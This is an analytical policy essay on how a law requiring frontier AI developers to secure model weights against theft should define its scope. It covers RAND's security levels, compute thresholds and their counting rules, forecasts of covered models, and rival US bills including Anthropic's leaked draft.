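# Which developers and models a frontier AI security law should cover

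## What a security mandate protects and how its coverage can go wrong

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their day. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's help or consent. Some researchers and lawmakers want a security mandate, a legal duty for developers to protect such models against theft and tampering. The strongest version would require defences that hold against foreign intelligence services, and these cost so much that the law has to choose which developers must build them.

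### What a thief gains

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) describes them as settings of signal strength inside a neural network, where a high weight on a connection makes the model treat that connection as important. Training means running an enormous dataset through the network and gradually adjusting the weights to reduce errors. The final weights contain everything the model has learned.

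The best-known study of how to protect model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed some thirty experts. The report concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything that was hard to get, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in training method. It cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the architecture (the layout of the network, which the structure of the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words of text.

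Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry effort to design defences against states, argues in the talk *Security* that the lost investment is the smaller part of the damage when a model's weights are stolen. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that serves a closed model over the internet can also watch for abuse and shut accounts, but it can't monitor, cut off or recall a copy on a thief's own machines. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern Meta and the French company Mistral.

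Much of the harm from such a theft would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call this an externality, and Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, makes it the main argument for a mandate in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which would not reduce the developer's peacetime profits. Competition adds to the problem because a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not. Developers have good commercial reasons to guard their weights, but on this argument they will do so only as far as is profitable, which is less than the public needs. How much more protection the public needs depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) accept in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that someone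 who thinks the risk is lower may reasonably prefer industry certification or voluntary cooperation to a mandate.

Securing a model's weights does not prevent every way of obtaining its abilities. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October on an attempt in Congress to address it. The ideas behind a model can also leak. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Weights are easier to legislate about because they take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice, and because most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

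### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; crude attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Skilled individual hackers; strong groups for whom the target is a low priority |
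| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacker gangs, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state attackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations that the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its best people and tools |

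Only SL4 and SL5 count as state-level security. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of a capable intelligence service, while SL5, a much higher standard, should withstand such a service when one developer is its top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to a billion dollars.

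SL2 amounts to good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer cuts the number of people and programs that can touch the weights, because the attackers at this level include its own employees. At SL4 the developer relies on hardware instead of software for defences at the critical points, and has four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, and the developer keeps all weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection.

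Meeting a security level does not guarantee protection. RAND defines SL5 as protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best ones. RAND also says that its lists of measures are not a compliance standard. A statute that required "SL4" without further detail would therefore leave unclear whether a developer complies by installing the listed measures or by withstanding the attacks SL4 is meant to stop.

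Developers still need to improve their security in either case. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of a decision to do so.

### What SL4 and SL5 cost

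Few dollar figures are available. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, but that is for government-owned facilities that the state and industry would build together, and the essay gives no breakdown. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude for a national SL5 programme, not as an estimate of what a law would cost one company. RAND notes that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, but does not estimate what SL4 would cost a single company.

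Strict security slows research, but the slowdown is hard to measure. Under the Task Force's draft for SL5, systems that use the weights directly sit in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical cap on how much data can leave. Anything above the cap travels on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this may rule out training one model across several sites, which companies do now. Staff need deep vetting, and two people must authorise critical operations.

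*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how this would affect a researcher's work. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool. Some experiments would become impossible because their results would carry too much information about the weights out of the secure network. Researchers could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and they could not freely use the newest model to speed up their own work. The essay predicts that safety research would suffer at least as much as other research, since so much of it consists of probing the most capable model available, but still concludes that the security is worth these losses. Thiergart adds that the strict compartments of American intelligence programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that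 government clearances take too long for an industry with so many foreign staff.

Neither puts a percentage on the slowdown. RAND's experts disagreed even about individual measures. Some called limiting the rate at which data leaves systems that hold weights very useful and nearly painless, while others called it useless and very harmful to legitimate work. It seems safe to assume that research would slow down at SL4 and SL5, but any estimate of how much would be close to a guess.

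### Over-coverage and under-coverage

American law mostly requires measures far cheaper than reaching a set security level such as SL4. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their risk frameworks and report incidents. An Illinois act that takes effect in January 2027 goes further and, according to Nee, requires safeguards against theft of and tampering with weights. Federal policy rests on a voluntary framework. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. As of December 2026, a duty to reach a set level remains a proposal. Mitch and colleagues sketch one with tiers according to risk, which would need a new act of Congress.

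Where a law should draw its line depends heavily on whether it requires developers to describe their protections or to reach a set level of protection. Any line will cover some developers whose models would do little harm if stolen (over-coverage) and leave out some whose models would do a lot (under-coverage).

A Duty imposes a cost *c* on a developer and everyone who depends on its work, and can be expected to prevent an amount *h* of public harm at that developer. An ideal rule covers a developer exactly when *h* is larger than *c*. Covering a developer when *h* is smaller wastes *c* − *h*, and the loss from leaving one out when *h* is larger is *h* − *c*. Both amounts are small if the duty is only to publish a report. To use invented figures, if the report costs a company $1 million and SL4 costs it $1 billion, a rule that covers ten harmless companies wastes about $10 million when it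 requires the report and about $10 billion when it requires SL4.

Under-coverage also does more harm in a security mandate than in a reporting law. When a reporting law omits a company, the public lacks a document, but the legislature can require it the next year. Amending a security mandate can't recover the weights if somebody has already stolen a model from a company the mandate left out.

When it is unclear which companies a reporting law should cover, it therefore makes sense to cover more than necessary. The same approach doesn't suit a mandate at SL4 or SL5, because covering too many companies has serious drawbacks, as does covering too few.

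A costly duty also gives a developer just below the threshold a strong financial reason to stay there, perhaps by training a slightly smaller model or splitting itself in two. A developer that avoids coverage gains an advantage over its covered rivals, so the law contributes to the race Nevo describes. Thieves can also adapt by targeting the capable model with the weakest security. Mitch and colleagues, however, warn that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms, limit innovation and harm American competitiveness.

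Both mistakes are slow to undo. The Task Force wrote its draft around measures such as secure buildings and specially designed chips because nobody can add them at short notice. A company that the law covers too late may need years to catch up, and one that it covers needlessly will have started construction before anyone notices the mistake.

These points matter less at lower security levels. Many companies already have much of SL1 and SL2 in place, so a law that required SL2 for too many developers would do little damage.

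### Which models, which developers, from what moment

Writing a scope rule means settling three separate questions about who must comply, and a test that works well for one may be useless for another.

The rule must specify which models to protect, because the danger of a theft depends on what the stolen model can do. RAND leaves aside models whose weights are not critical to secure. A large company may train dozens of models in a year, and a rule that required the same security for all of them as for the best one would mostly protect harmless files.

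A security law must also specify which **developers** it covers, because much of what SL4 and SL5 require, such as vetting staff and putting up fences, applies to the organisation as a whole. A rule can easily miss the copies held by customers who run the model on their own premises, which RAND lists among the places where weights need protection. A duty that binds only the company that trained the model does not cover those copies.

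The **moment** the duty begins is the easiest of the three to get wrong. According to Mills, the American AI Security Act, a House bill of September 2026, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before their release. Release is a natural trigger for checking what customers could do with a model, but it is late for preventing theft, because the weights can be stolen during training. Thiergart and colleagues' main case for SL5 is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model may earn more through internal use than on the market. Even the end of training is late if the defences take years to build. A law can start the duty before training, based on a forecast that may be wrong, or it can accept a period in which a dangerous model has weaker protection. As a partial solution, Nevo suggests that small secure pilot facilities could also hold, in an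 emergency, a model found to be dangerous only after training.

### Five invented developers

The five companies below are hypothetical, so that every test can be applied to the same cases. The last column includes the model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it (10^26 is a hundred million billion billion).

| Developer | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Model |
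|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large AI company | $20 billion | $15 billion | Closed; 5×10^26 operations |
| B, a start-up | None | $1.5 billion | Unreleased; 2×10^26 operations |
| C, a small AI company | $80 million | $150 million | Closed and distilled, strong at cyberattack; 4×10^24 operations |
| D, an open-weight developer | $600 million | $1.2 billion | D will publish the weights; 2×10^26 operations |
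| E, a retailer | $50 billion | $300 million | For customer service, weak at anything dangerous; 3×10^25 operations |

A is the easy case because almost any test would cover it and it can afford a great deal of protection. E has more than twice A's revenue, but no intelligence service would bother to steal its model, so requiring E to meet SL4 would be a clear case of over-coverage.

C's model took less than a seventh of the computation of E's, but it is the one a criminal group would want. Mitch and colleagues hold that requirements should be proportionate both to a company's risk and to its capacity. For C these two aims conflict, and no coverage test can solve that problem. The model may need SL4, but C has 80 million dollars of revenue and probably cannot build it.

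B has no revenue and has not released a product, so a rule based on revenue or release would not cover it, although its weights took as much computation as D's and are just as easy to copy. D plans to publish its weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, so a mandate could protect D's model only for the weeks or months between training and publication.

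## Training compute as the test

The United States and the European Union both used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, when they first tried to single out the most capable AI models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the main reason is that thresholds offer an easy, though not always accurate, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Advance notice is especially useful for a security mandate because developers have to finish their defences before there is anything to steal.

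### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over the whole training process. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate. Each of a model's parameters (for practical purposes, its weights) takes part in about six operations for every token of training text. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token. The other four or so go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, training compute *C* is therefore

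*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. It holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models instead use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *P* should be the number of parameters active per token.

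Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 FLOP

This is just under 10^26 operations. The developer can check the result by multiplying the number of chips it uses by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second. If 30,000 of them run for 75 days at half that speed, they perform 9.6×10^25 operations.

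Now suppose the developer uses another 10^25 operations to improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts. The total is now 1.06×10^26. If a law sets its threshold at 10^26 and doesn't say whether reinforcement learning counts, it is unclear whether this developer has to build state-level security (RAND's SL4 or SL5).

### What goes into the total

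There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend that laws do the same. They point out that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model (train it further for a particular purpose) many times, and recounting its compute each time would be a large burden for little gain. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, so counting only pre-training leaves out more of the work that makes a model capable.

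The European Commission takes the opposite approach and tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless that data is public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges the weights of several models adds up the compute used to build each one. Tests of the finished model do not count, nor do experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned.

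The table applies both approaches to the invented model, with made-up amounts for the additional work.

| Work | Operations | Pre-training only | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.6×10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1×10^25 | Does not count | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 4×10^24 | Does not count | Counts |
| Failed experiments | 2×10^25 | Does not count | Does not count |
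| Total | 1.3×10^26 | 9.6×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |

The model is above 10^26 under the EU's rules and below it if only pre-training counts. The EU's approach seems better for a security mandate, because the aim is to protect the weights, and reinforcement learning changes them just as pre-training does. The same reasoning supports leaving out failed experiments, since a thief who copies the weights gets nothing from a run that never affected them. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy should count, because it contributed to the final weights.

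One of the EU's exemptions is poorly suited to a security law. When a developer distils a model from a stronger one, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the new model's total, even though some of the stronger model's abilities end up in the new model's weights.

Even with clear rules, the total is an estimate. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a reported 1.1×10^26 could be anything from 7.7×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. Heim and Koessler think the exact measurement method is not critical, because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is around ten weeks' growth. Their reasoning is fair for a legislator choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, but not for a company near the threshold when the duty may cost it a billion dollars. A statute could settle such cases by specifying which end of the range applies.

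### The American and European lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training above these thresholds and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also had to report how they protected model weights from physical theft and hacking, but the order did not require any particular level of protection. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

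The main American threshold, 10^26 operations, was meant for future models. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it as of July 2024, while outside estimates put one biological model above the lower threshold for such models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a separate threshold for biology makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so many organisations can afford to train one. Data quality also affects these tools more than it affects general models, and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute.

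The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The most advanced models of 2023 were trained with roughly that much compute, and the Commission thought nobody yet understood their abilities well enough. Outside estimates put both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider can rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable, but the duties apply until the European Commission agrees. The provider's safeguards do not count as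 evidence of this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, at 1.1×10^26 under the EU's count, the limit is about 3.7×10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a "model with systemic risk" (the Act's term for models that carry the extra duties just described), the limit is a third of 10^25. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same additional text takes more compute in a larger model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a fixed amount of 3×10^25 for fine-tuning.

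Neither version would suit a security mandate. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at present, and someone who fine-tunes a powerful model with 1% of that compute still holds a file as dangerous as the original. The file is equally useful to a thief whether or not its holder counts as the provider. A mandate would be safer if it covered every company that holds a copy of the weights, regardless of how much the company has modified them.

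In September 2026, the EU's compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations (Article 51, *AI Act Documents*), although legislators had amended the Act that year (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, latest update). The same article requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, however, the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

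Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules tied to the compute threshold by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### How well compute predicts danger

Heim and Koessler give four main reasons for using compute thresholds: compute correlates with capability, developers can measure it cheaply, they know it before training ends, and outsiders can check it. Most of the dispute is about the correlation.

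More training compute reduces a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Researchers have measured this relation in detail and call the resulting formulas scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and a more able model can do more harm in the wrong hands, but these later links are less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that scores then jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. The jumps could still matter to a security law even if that is true, because a cyberattack that almost works has also failed. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because each step from compute to risk is only a correlation.

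Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that trains language models, contains the broadest set of objections. Better data, a better architecture and improvements after pre-training can all make a model more capable with little or no additional compute. One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performs worse than a Llama-3 model with 8 billion. The example is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' sizes, not their training compute. By the formula above, a small model can use as much compute as a large one if it trains on enough text. Heim and Koessler would add that a developer can't cut compute and keep the same abilities unless its methods improve. Methods do improve, though, so models trained with the amount of compute set by a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

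Cohere also denies that capability determines risk. It argues that the danger depends on what is in the training data, how a company deploys the model and what it has done to make the model safe. On this view, judging a model by its compute is like judging the danger of electricity by its wattage without asking whether it flows through a refrigerator or a loose wire.

This objection is strong against using compute for AI regulation in general, but weaker against using it for a security mandate. A thief decides how to use a stolen model, so the developer's careful deployment offers no protection, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. The danger then depends mostly on what the model can do, so compute should predict the danger of a stolen model somewhat better than that of a model in ordinary use. Training data still matters, since two models trained with equal compute can differ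 greatly in their knowledge of biology or hacking.

The claim that compute is easy to measure holds up better. Cohere complains that nobody has settled how to count compute for systems built from several models. Adding up the compute of every component may exaggerate the risk, while counting each one separately may hide it. Cohere accepts that clearer rules could solve this, and the EU has since written many of them.

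Heim and Koessler also value compute because it tracks cost, so a threshold spares universities and small companies. They estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run cost about 7 million dollars at 10^25 operations and 70 million at 10^26. These figures work well for a law that requires a report, but they are less reassuring for SL4, because a company that can spend 70 million dollars on a training run may be far from able to pay for defences against an intelligence service.

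### A test that works before the weights exist

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. By then the developer has weights worth stealing, including the copies it saves during training. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance and has to reserve tens of thousands of chips for the run. Heim and Koessler conclude that a developer expecting a very large run can have strong security in place when the run begins.

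EU law already works partly in this way. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training is not complete. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later work may push the model over. The Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with the main pre-training run, and the AI Act requires cybersecurity throughout that life where appropriate.

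A mandate should be based on the total compute a developer expects to use, rather than the amount used so far. The invented model's developer, for example, could finish pre-training at 9.6×10^25 operations on ordinary servers and cross 10^26 only weeks later, during reinforcement learning. If the duty began only then, a thief could already have taken the pre-trained weights, which hold most of the model's knowledge.

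Developers can't tell from a compute forecast whether a model will be dangerous, so some will protect a model that turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler would let them relax the measures once tests show that the model is harmless. This works well for some measures, since a developer can shorten its approval procedures or give more staff access within days. But it can't get back the money it has spent on a secure building, so at SL4 and SL5 much of the cost of a wrong forecast is permanent.

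The warning may also come too late. The run in the example takes 75 days, and detailed plans for it might exist some months earlier, but the special buildings and chips needed for SL5 take years. A law could address this by forbidding any run above the threshold until the defences are ready. Developers would then have to start building the defences based on their plans for models two or three generations ahead. This would be much more restrictive than anything in the American order or the AI Act, but without something like it, a compute threshold would often identify the right model too late to protect it at SL5.

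### Who checks the figure

Heim and Koessler expect outsiders to be able to verify training compute, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without looking at the customer's data or code. In practice, nobody verifies it for regulators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that all three have relied on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to check that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed all its large training runs.

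Regulators could start with cloud companies' billing records, which already show the type of chip and the hours of use. Ansari rates this method as ready for use now. But each company sees only its own customers, so a developer could split a run among several providers, and one that trains in its own data centre would not appear in any cloud company's records. Software that recognises AI training from patterns of power and network use has reached 95% accuracy with ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that tries to disguise the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation.

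Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a developer that wants to cheat. A law passed now couldn't rely on tamper-resistant meters, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

How much this weakens the test depends on how close a developer is to the threshold. To hide a run five times above it, a developer would have to conceal thousands of chips and their electricity use, and keep many employees from revealing what they know. A developer 10% above it only has to choose convenient assumptions, because the difference would fall within the EU's margin of error. Legal powers to request information can help. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according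 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The answers still come from the developer, but a regulator can compare them with chip purchases, cloud contracts and the records of assumptions that the Commission expects providers to keep.

### The two lines and the five developers

A threshold of 10^26 operations covers the large company A, the start-up B and the open-weight developer D. It leaves out the retailer E, whose model took 3×10^25, and the small company C, whose model took 4×10^24. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds only E, the clearest case of over-coverage.

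A compute test correctly covers B, which a revenue test would miss. The AI Act might not cover B yet, because its definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A security mandate that borrowed the EU's threshold would therefore need a different definition. A compute threshold alone can't separate C from E correctly, because any threshold low enough to cover C also covers E. The Commission could designate C, and E could ask it to lift the presumption, but both would require a judgement about capability.

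## How many developers a fixed compute line covers

In 2023 only the most advanced models had taken around 10^25 operations to train. Leading models now take about 10^27, according to David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This hundredfold increase is about what one would expect if training runs grew fourfold a year for three years and four months. A law with its line at 10^25 now covers models far behind the best ones. Under a security mandate, each extra developer above the line may have to build its own secure site and vet its own staff.

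### Why the number rises each year

Compute thresholds are set in operations, so a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to cross as the price of compute falls. For illustration, if the price halved every two years, the run of 10^25 operations that Heim and Koessler priced at about $7 million in 2024 would cost $3.5 million in 2026 and $1.75 million in 2028, and many more companies could afford it. Established developers would also train more models above the threshold, because a company that could once pay for a single run above 10^25 could later pay for several, including runs for smaller models meant to be cheap to use.

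The number of developers a fixed line covers also depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. In a hypothetical industry, developers train 15 models a year that are within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, 30 that are ten to a hundred times smaller, and 60 that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold about every 20 months.

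| Time | Largest run | New models a year above 10^25 | New models a year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 15 | 15 |
| After 20 months | 10^27 | 45 | 15 |
| After 40 months | 10^28 | 105 | 15 |

By the end of this example, a fixed line covers seven times as many new models a year, even though the mix of large and small models never changes. The increase also speeds up, because more organisations can afford small runs than large ones, so each tenfold step brings in more organisations than the last.

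### Counts so far and a forecast to 2028

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers. Most of the compute figures are outside estimates, since developers rarely publish their training compute.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that developers will use for training, then divided it among large and small runs in the same pattern as past years. Their 90% range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before, as in the made-up industry.

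Going from 30 models in June 2025 to the forecast's low end of 103 at the end of 2028 takes only about 21 new models a year, while reaching the high end of 306 takes about 79 a year. Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross the EU's line is consistent with any rate in that range, and it makes it unlikely that the forecast was far too high. For the 10^26 line, the best evidence is the growth of the largest runs. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 in July 2024, and if Sacks's figure is right, the leaders are now at ten times that line.

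The cost of a security mandate depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models counted above, because one secure site can protect all of a company's models. Epoch AI's count averages roughly two and a half models per developer. If that ratio held, Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25 would mean about 40 to 120 developers by the end of 2028. The ratio could easily change, rising if the leading companies released more versions of each model and falling if many newcomers trained one model each.

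A running total also includes models that nobody uses any more. An old model's weights are still worth protecting while they exist, but the developer can delete them, and a mandate should end the duty to protect them once they are deleted. Neither the count nor the forecast subtracts deleted models, so both probably overstate how many models would need protection at any one time.

### A line that moves with the largest run

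Kumar and Manning's alternative is to define the line relative to the largest training run to date. Their example covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Under this rule, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth.

With the largest run at 10^27, the relative line would be at 10^26. It would initially cover the same invented developers as a fixed line there (the large company A, the start-up B and the open-weight developer D). At fourfold growth a year, the largest run doubles in six months, which moves the line to 2×10^26, the level of B's and D's models. Soon afterwards the law would no longer cover either developer, although their weights would be just as capable as before.

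Whether that is a mistake depends on who steals the weights. A criminal group with no strong model of its own could do as much harm with B's weights after the line had moved as before, unless an equally capable model could by then be downloaded for free. An intelligence service from a country with good AI companies would gain less, because its own developers would be catching up with B. A relative line therefore suits the state-level standards, SL4 and SL5, better than SL3. A developer whose model falls behind might reasonably drop the most expensive defences, but letting it drop all of them would be reckless.

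The relative line also makes planning harder. A developer knows its own next run but not its rivals', and a single company that trained a model at 10^28 would lift the line to 10^27 and release nearly every other developer from coverage. A developer could spend three years on an SL5 facility and then no longer be covered. A regulator with the power to move the line could reduce the problem by announcing each year's figure well in advance and keeping a model covered for a set period after it crosses the line. The regulator would still have to know the size of the largest run, and so far regulators have only developers' own figures for that.

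### The bill that Anthropic drafted

The argument about fixed lines became a public dispute in October 2026. On 16 October, the news outlet Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Sacks objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks accepted some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that a line at 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November, Sacks added that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms.

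The objection is strongest if compute is the only test, but Anthropic's published proposal also tests a developer's size. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June covers a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. But he also said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft probably included the size test.

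Sacks's prediction fails under the size test. A start-up that trains a model for a few million dollars would cross the compute line but still have no obligations. Because the framework adjusts the $500 million AI revenue threshold only for inflation, more companies will pass it as the industry grows, but most people would not call a company of that size a start-up.

If the draft dropped the size test, Sacks would be right that the number of covered developers would keep rising, and many of them would have models far behind the frontier. But "most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, because the forecast is for at most about 300 models worldwide by the end of 2028, and most start-ups that use AI build on somebody else's model and never train a large one.

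A bill could unintentionally cover a very large number of small firms if it counts a model's original training toward the total of anyone who fine-tunes it. A start-up can download an open-weight model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and adjust it for a few thousand dollars. Under such a rule, the modified model would be above the line. How the law treats modified models may matter more to start-ups than whether the line is 10^25 or 10^26.

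Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts its compute line at 10^26, counting the original run and any later "substantial modification". The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model or started to, and has higher tiers for developers that spent more on AI over the previous 36 months. Its compute line is ten times Anthropic's, but it sets no minimum revenue or spending for frontier developers. B, with no revenue and a model at 2×10^26, would be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic's framework would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion in a single year. Anthropic's framework could therefore be easier on a start-up, despite its lower compute line.

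### What the draft would require

Sacks's objection also depends on what a covered company has to do. Most public criticism of the draft, unlike his, was that it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices but let the evaluators certify themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim still thought the draft's provisions on company security were good, and an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

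The June framework gives the fuller account of the security duties Anthropic has in mind. A covered developer would have to:

- run a security programme for its weights, its training and inference systems and its internal development processes, against both outsiders and insiders
- describe the programme publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request
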